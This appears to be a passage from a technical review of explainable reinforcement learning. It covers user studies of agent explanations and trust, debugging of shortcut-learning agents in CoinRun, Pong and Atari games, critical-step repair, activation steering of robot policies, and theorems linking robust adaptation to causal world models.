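Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked people to work out why an agent had failed. Their agent uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains the policy on the model's predictions. The world model estimates the transition probabilities, Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). To explain why the agent did not take an action that the user expected, the method works as follows:

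1. The user names the expected action.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state to which this action would have led.
3. A reverse world model, which estimates Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), works back from that state to the situation the agent should have been in beforehand.
4. The program displays this situation as an image.

The reverse model learns from the same records as the ordinary one, but in reverse time order. For example, if an agent walks past the place where the stove used to be, the image could still show the stove.

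The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simulated world where nothing was ever out of place. They then removed, moved or obstructed an object, and each agent failed or became inefficient. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense.

Seventy people took part, assigned at random to a group of 37 with explanations and a group of 33 without. Everyone watched a video of each of four failures and saw four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants then identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, which gives a one in 16 chance of guessing correctly. The results supported all four hypotheses:

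- Diagnosis: the explanation group found the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the other group.
- Satisfaction: the explanation group was more satisfied with the error reports (p ≈ 0.004).
- Trust: it gave higher ratings on a trust questionnaire (p ≈ 0.03).
- Mental effort: it reported a lower workload (p ≈ 0.0001), although both groups took about the same time.

Explanations improved diagnosis in all four scenarios. The improvement was largest when an essential object had moved, with 86.5% of participants finding the cause with explanations and 33.3% without. When a non-essential object was missing, only 27.0% found the cause with explanations, compared with 3.0% without.

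This is good evidence that people can use such images to find out what has changed in an agent's surroundings. But the images nearly reveal the answer, because a person can compare them with the snapshots and look for the difference. The reverse model also finds a situation in which the expected action would have led to the desired result, but the agent might not choose that action there. Feeding the generated situation to the policy would test whether it does.

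The result for trust is harder to interpret. Both groups saw the same agents fail, so higher trust in those agents did not reflect greater competence. One questionnaire item was "I am wary of the tool", so some participants may have rated the error reports instead of the agent. No participant had to rely on an agent, so the study does not test the fourth step.

### Choosing the safer agent

In *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025), the agents have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The method estimates the reward the agent can expect from each action and the action's risk, which is the expected discounted total of future safety violations. It adds both to a graph that summarises the policy. Each node is a group of similar states with a description in English, and the arrows show the agent's actions and how likely each transition is.

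The graphs had limited faithfulness. They correctly predicted 63.4% of an agent's actions under normal conditions, but only 42.8% when an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. For agents with added safety mechanisms, they predicted 31.7% to 34.3%. Even someone who understood such a graph perfectly would often mispredict the agent's next action.

Shefin and colleagues tested the explanations on 270 people, 30 for each combination of three kinds of explanation and three safety mechanisms. Participants watched videos of an agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety mechanism. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Finally, they saw an agent with a safety mechanism and one without, and chose which they thought was safer.

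| Explanation | Correct about unprotected agents | Correct about protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL, which combines them | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the results for the three safety mechanisms. Adding the two estimates to the graph made little difference to which agent people chose, and none to their accuracy about unprotected agents. The advantage for protected agents is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The published average with the graph alone is 73.7%, but the separate results for the three mechanisms average 64.5%.

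The study had no group without explanations, and Shefin and colleagues give no significance tests. All participants had watched the unprotected agent fail and the protected one succeed under attack, so they could have identified the safer agent from the videos alone. The study is therefore weak evidence that the explanations helped people judge safety.

### Following a robot's advice

To test the fourth step, researchers need people to act on an agent's advice and experience the consequences, at least in a simulation. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) had 61 students at a military college search buildings with a simulated robot. The robot scanned each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then reported whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time but prevented injury.

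The robot used a planner with an explicit belief rather than a trained network, so it could report a probability with its advice, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." It assessed 12 of the 15 buildings in each mission correctly. Its mistakes came from one faulty component, and its confidence was lower when this component conflicted with the other sensors. Each participant completed eight missions, four of them with a robot that reported its confidence.

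| | No confidence reported | Confidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding, out of 7 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Identified the faulty component | 41% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues note that with confidence reports, people followed the advice about as often as it was right. The corridor example shows that this alone doesn't make their trust warranted. But we can also use the first two rows to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice. Let R be the share of all decisions in which they followed right advice, and W the share in which they followed wrong advice. Then R + W is the share of advice followed. Rejecting wrong advice is also correct, so the share of correct decisions is R + (0.2 − W).

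Solving these equations shows that without confidence reports, people followed about 86% of the right advice and practically all of the wrong advice. With the reports, they followed 90% of the right advice and only about 35% of the wrong advice. The fourth step predicts this change. People without the reports did worse than the 80% they would have achieved by always obeying the robot, because it was right nearly every time they overruled it.

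A later robot in the same series learned by reinforcement. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarises the experiment, in which participants searched 45 buildings. The program represented the robot's current policy as a decision tree. The first type of explanation described the path through the tree that led to each decision, and the second described how the tree had changed as the robot learned. People who received both explanations followed the advice more often and made more correct decisions than people who received only the first or neither. The main difference was that they more often followed advice not to wear the gear.

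### Explanations as a sign of competence

One objection is that people take any explanation, whatever its content, as a sign that the agent is competent, and so rely on the agent too much. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) provide some of the clearest evidence for this in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. They analysed data from 140 people who each worked with a scouting robot that either never made a mistake or had a faulty camera. The robot gave no explanation, reported its confidence, or reported what each sensor had detected.

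| Robot and explanation | Stated trust, out of 7 | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Perfect, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Perfect, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Perfect, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

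When the robots reported their confidence, people trusted the faulty one almost exactly as much as the perfect one. Judging by these ratings alone, the explanations kept people from noticing the difference in competence.

People who worked with the faulty robot made far more correct decisions when it gave either explanation. Wang and colleagues say these people may have trusted the robot more because it was more useful. A robot that indicates when it might be wrong is more useful than one that makes the same mistakes without warning. On this interpretation, the higher trust was largely deserved, even though the robot was no more accurate.

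Trust ratings also depend on more than the explanation. Gurney and colleagues analysed ratings from people who had received the same scripted advice but differed in how well they used it. In one experiment, people whose share of correct choices was 10 percentage points higher rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher, on average, on a seven-point scale. The analysis controlled for the type of robot and how often each person followed its advice. If an explanation leads to better decisions, some of the rise in trust may come from the person's own success.

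These replies work only when the robot is less confident when it is wrong. If it had been just as confident in its mistakes, people could not have used the number to identify them and might have followed more of the wrong advice. This is a concern for trained networks because their uncertainty estimates are often unreliable.

The 2018 study found another drawback to having the robot report its confidence. People who received these reports felt they understood the robot better but were less able to name the faulty component. Wang and colleagues suggest that people without the reports had to work out for themselves what was wrong. An explanation can therefore help a teammate decide when to follow a robot while making them worse at finding what needs repair. Sensor readings might serve both purposes, but the 2016 study measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood.

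### Showing people an agent's memory

None of these studies showed people what an agent remembered. DreamerV3 carries an encoding of its history from step to step, but participants in Singh and colleagues' study saw only images of the situations it expected. An image of the corridor's junction would not show whether the agent remembered the lamp.

Neither the scouting robot study nor xSRL shows how people respond to a trained network's epistemic uncertainty, for example when an agent enters a situation unlike any in its training. The robot's confidence came from an explicit belief about the buildings, so it concerned state uncertainty. xSRL's risk estimates describe expected harm, not how sure the agent is of those estimates.

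An experiment on memory could use two corridor agents that both read the sign when the penalty is 0.3, one because it has forgotten the lamp and the other because it trusts the lamp too little. Participants would watch both agents and then decide whether to follow each one's turn on walks where the sign is broken. The forgetful agent would be right 50% of the time, and the agent that remembers the lamp would be right 80% of the time. One group would see only the agents' behaviour, a second would also see what each agent remembered, and a third would see a false record of each agent's memory. If the second group relied more on the agent that remembered the lamp, the display would have helped people judge competence. If the third group relied on an agent more whenever its record showed a memory, people would be treating the display itself as evidence of competence.

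## Debugging and adaptation: whether explanations help to change an agent

Someone who finds an agent unreliable can stop using it or try to debug it, which means finding the cause of a fault and removing it. An explanation can help find the cause without helping to remove it. For example, participants in Singh and colleagues' study often identified why an agent had failed, but nobody then had to fix it.

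"Adaptation" here can mean that people change an agent, for instance by retraining it or editing its weights, or that the agent copes with conditions that differ from its training without anyone changing it. The two senses are connected because many faults appear only under changed conditions. If the prize in the corridor was always on the left during training, an agent that always turns left will find it every time until the prize moves.

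### Failures in CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent has to jump past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In 2020, researchers tried to explain why a network without memory failed to complete about 1 level in 200.

Only the coin brings a reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly the probability that it will complete the level. The researchers attributed this estimate to the activity of a hidden layer instead of to pixels. If A is the layer's activity and F the rest of the network, the value is F(A). They used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from zero activity to the actual activity:

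attribution = A × (average of ∂F/∂a at a = αA, for α from 0 to 1)

The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0). Suppose that F depends on a single number a, rising with slope 1 until a = 1 and staying flat after that. At a = 2 the ordinary gradient is zero, as if a didn't matter. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full rise in F.

The researchers then sorted the layer's activity into a few groups and labelled each group by looking at the images that activated it most. The labels included buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. For each frame of a game, they could show which objects raised the value estimate and which lowered it.

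In one failure, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw and drifted too far to the right. By the time the buzzsaw came back into view, the agent could not avoid it. In another failure, the agent lost sight of the platform on which it was about to land. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common each kind of failure is. Some errors had no effect on behaviour. For example, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a background shape for a coin.

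To test their labels, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one group's direction of activity. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels:

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

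Each edit mainly increased the intended failures, which is good evidence that the labelled activity helps the agent avoid these objects. The rise for enemies moving right may be because enemies can turn round. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network hit them in 32.2% of levels. The edited network hit them much less often, so it must have had another way of detecting them.

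These edits confirmed part of the diagnosis, but they all made the agent worse. Giving the network a memory might fix the failure with the hidden buzzsaw, but the researchers did not try it. A memory can also introduce new faults, such as the lasting disturbance that unfamiliar frames caused in other agents.

The method also worked worst on the agents that most needed debugging. Networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers rated about 20% of their features as interpretable on average. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, so the exact interpretability percentages are unreliable.

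### The wrong paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle when they should have followed the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). An agent can therefore put its own paddle in the right place by copying the opponent's height.

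They found the shortcut with agents called SCoBots, which have to make their decisions from named concepts. A SCoBot works in three stages:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
2. It computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers. After training, a program converts it into a decision tree that people can read.

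On one frame of Pong, the path through the decision tree depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. To test this dependence, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. The SCoBots then did no better than a random player, and neither did ordinary deep networks. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem in the deep networks because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

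The researchers repaired the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, where a deep network scored 16.4 and random play scored −20.7. The SCoBot had scored 17.2 before the repair, so the researchers could not have detected either the fault or the repair from the ordinary score.

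This is one of the clearest cases in which an explanation led to a successful repair, but it depended on favourable conditions. The SCoBots received almost perfect object positions from the game's memory, and people had chosen the concepts in advance. The tree explained only the SCoBot, while the evidence about the deep networks came from hiding the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues did not repair the deep networks.

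They also gave SCoBots other kinds of guidance, including extra rewards. These are some of the scores before and after:

| Game | Without guidance | With guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but the unguided agent stayed on the bottom floor because punching monkeys there earns more points. With a reward for moving towards the joey, the agent completed the level. In Skiing, the researchers first tried rewarding the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. In Boxing, guidance lowered the score, perhaps because the researchers had removed concepts that the agent needed.

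CoinRun agents can learn a similar shortcut. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues report that when di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. An attribution showing that a coin raises the value estimate therefore doesn't establish that the agent is trying to get the coin.

### Agents in easier games

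Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar faults across Atari games. They changed values in the console's memory to create over 200 variations of 33 games, most of them intended to be easier. In one variation of Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped.

The study compared agents and people on 15 games, with one variation of each. About 130 people took part, each playing one game. People's scores rose in 13 of the variations, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pacman, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of them. Changes of colour barely affected agents that worked from lists of objects, but most changes to the rules or the opponents still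 affected them.

The scores alone don't establish Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A lower score in an easier game could come from a shortcut like the one in Pong or from a network that handles any unfamiliar image badly. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people could keep learning during the 15 minutes they spent on each version, while the agents' weights were fixed. The results do show that a high score in the training game is poor evidence that an agent will cope with small changes to it.

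### Retraining from critical steps

Some methods look for the steps that decided an episode's outcome and focus the repair on them. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The model also learns how steps and episodes resemble one another, and its last stage is a weighted sum over time steps. *EDGE* treats the steps with the largest weights as critical. It doesn't need access to the agent's network.

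To repair an agent, the program replays each lost game up to ten times with random actions at the five most critical consecutive steps. If the agent then wins, the program stores those states and actions in a table. In later games, the agent uses a stored action whenever it reaches almost exactly the same state, and otherwise follows its old policy.

Guo and colleagues also tested the reverse, making the agent act randomly at 30 steps that were often critical in its victories. They used Pong and two contests between simulated bodies. These are the changes in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

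| Game | Sabotage, EDGE | Sabotage, best rival | Repair, EDGE | Repair, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

Sabotage had a much larger effect than repair, which is to be expected because people can know when an agent must act well without knowing what it should do. The main comparison has no condition with randomly chosen steps, so we can't tell how much of the damage 30 random actions would have caused at any point in the game.

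Examining what happened during the critical steps led to a better repair. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker, and one blocker had learned to win by falling over in a way that confused the runner. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at the steps EDGE had identified as critical in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 25.4 for the best rival method.

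In the corridor, a method like this would find that the turn at the junction decides the reward. But if the agent has forgotten the lamp, the fault occurred earlier, when it failed to keep the signal in memory. Replaying the junction with random turns would find the correct turn for each failed walk, but a table that stored "turn right at the junction" would be wrong on half of all later walks.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) retrains the policy itself instead of adding a table. The method learns at which steps random actions would do little harm, and treats the other steps as critical. Training then starts some episodes from critical states and others from the usual starting points, so that the agent doesn't become good only at the critical moments. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In tests, this raised returns more than restarting from randomly chosen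 states did. EDGE's main comparison lacks this kind of control. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state, so it is hard to use on a physical robot.

### Steering robot policies through their internal features

Retraining a large robot policy is slow, so some researchers alter its internal activity while it runs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the fact that these policies develop from models that produce text. In each layer, part of the computation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

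output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ, summed over all neurons i

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i for input x. Each vector wᵢ makes some words more likely, so the researchers can label it with the words it makes most likely. They then choose a group of neurons with a shared meaning, such as "slow", and set their activity to a fixed number.

In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in the model OpenVLA produced movements that were 28% larger on average than activating "slow" ones. On a physical arm controlled by another model, π0-FAST, activating the "low" group of neurons gave the lowest paths when the arm carried a toy to a basket, but activating the "high" group made little difference compared with no intervention. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. These experiments show that some labelled features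 affect movement. Häon and colleagues did not test whether steering helps a robot complete its task when conditions change.

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, ran that kind of test in simulation. Their models predict future camera images as well as actions. They moved the camera, changed the gripper's starting position, or added noise to the images. They compared two ways of steering, both based on the average difference between the model's activity under normal and altered conditions. The simpler method, ActAdd, adds a fixed multiple of this difference. The other, WA-LQR, measures how far the current activity is from the desired level and applies a proportional correction, which it optimizes using a model of how each layer affects the next.

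| Model | Change | Success, no steering | ActAdd | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | camera moved | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
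| LingBot-VA | noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Most of these averages have a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so the 3-point gains for LingBot-VA could be due to chance, but the large gains with noise are convincing. Hong and colleagues had predicted that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer, because a simple linear rule could not separate its activity under normal conditions from its activity under altered ones. Across tasks and models, gains tended to be larger where the two were easier to separate.

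To steer an agent this way, someone must know what has changed and have examples with and without the change. A direction found on one task also helps only with certain others, and Hong and colleagues chose groups of tasks whose activity looked similar. The method therefore lets people adapt the agent to a known problem, but doesn't enable the agent to cope with a new one by itself.

Without any steering, LingBot-VA also did much better than Cosmos-Policy on noisy images, at 59.0% against 26.7% on the same tasks. This is possibly because noise changes its internal activity less, which would also make its activity with and without noise harder to separate. If so, researchers may have less to find and steer in a robust model than in a fragile one.

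### What an agent must know in order to adapt

The Pong agents failed because they relied on a correlation that disappeared when the opponent did. This suggests that an agent must know the causes in its environment to cope with a wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their theorem has four main premises:

- A causal graph with probabilities describes the environment, and the agent makes one decision in it.
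- The decision affects the agent's reward but none of the other variables that the reward depends on.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single decision rule is best under every change.
- The agent learns what has changed and then acts almost optimally, losing at most δ of the best expected reward. It does this for every change in a large class, which includes setting any variable to a fixed value and random mixtures of such changes.

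If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward, in all such environments except the rare ones where probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. If δ is small, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can adapt in this way.

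The proof works by finding the point at which a gradual change makes the agent switch decisions. Suppose that the corridor has no sign and the prize is on the left with probability g, which the agent knows. If the lamp shows left, the agent should turn left when

g × 0.8 > (1 − g) × 0.2

which is true when g is above 0.2. A researcher who doesn't know the lamp's reliability can lower g until the agent turns right after a "left" signal, and subtract the switching point from 1 to get 0.8. If the agent never loses more than 0.05 of the best average reward, it must switch somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25, so the estimate is between 0.75 and 0.85.

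To find which way causation runs between the lamp and the prize, the researcher fixes the lamp so that it always shows left. A good agent that knows this ignores the lamp and switches at g = 0.5. If the lamp determined where the prize was, fixing the lamp would move the prize, and the agent should still follow the lamp.

### Extensions and objections

The second premise excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the situation the agent faces next. In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) drop this premise for agents that observe the full state and can pursue many goals, each made up of several steps. The researcher has the agent choose between two goals, such as making a certain move succeed at most k times in n tries or making it succeed more than k times. The value of k at which the agent's choice changes is used to estimate the chance of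 success that the agent assigns to the move, and the estimate improves as n grows. This method recovers transition probabilities but not a causal graph of the separate variables. The result also gives no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

One objection is that no existing agent meets the theorem's premises. The agents that Blüml and colleagues tested failed under a handful of changes, and nobody told them what had changed. The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model will fail under some change in the class, but it doesn't identify which one. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may need only part of the model. For example, if the prize moves but the lamp never breaks, the agent doesn't need to know what a broken lamp would mean.

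Another objection is that the proof does not show that the agent has "learned" a model. It shows that a researcher could work out a model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may not compute with one. A huge table listing the right turn for every value of g and every condition of the lamp would pass the same test. Such a table would be far too large in any realistic environment, so a network that adapts widely probably stores something more compact, but that argument is not part of the proof.

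For the same reason, the theorem doesn't imply that people can read the model. It doesn't locate the model in the network or name its variables. A network can contain information that a linear probe can't find, as with the two numbers whose product gives the lamp's side. SCoBots are readable because people supplied the concepts, which is a separate design choice.

The proof's method could still help with debugging, because it requires only the agent's decisions. In the corridor without a sign, an agent that has forgotten the lamp switches at g = 0.5. An agent that remembers the signal but acts as if the lamp were right 65% of the time switches at g = 0.35. An engineer could therefore tell the two apart, provided that both had learned to take g into account. To repair either agent without retraining it, the engineer would still have to find the faulty part of its network.
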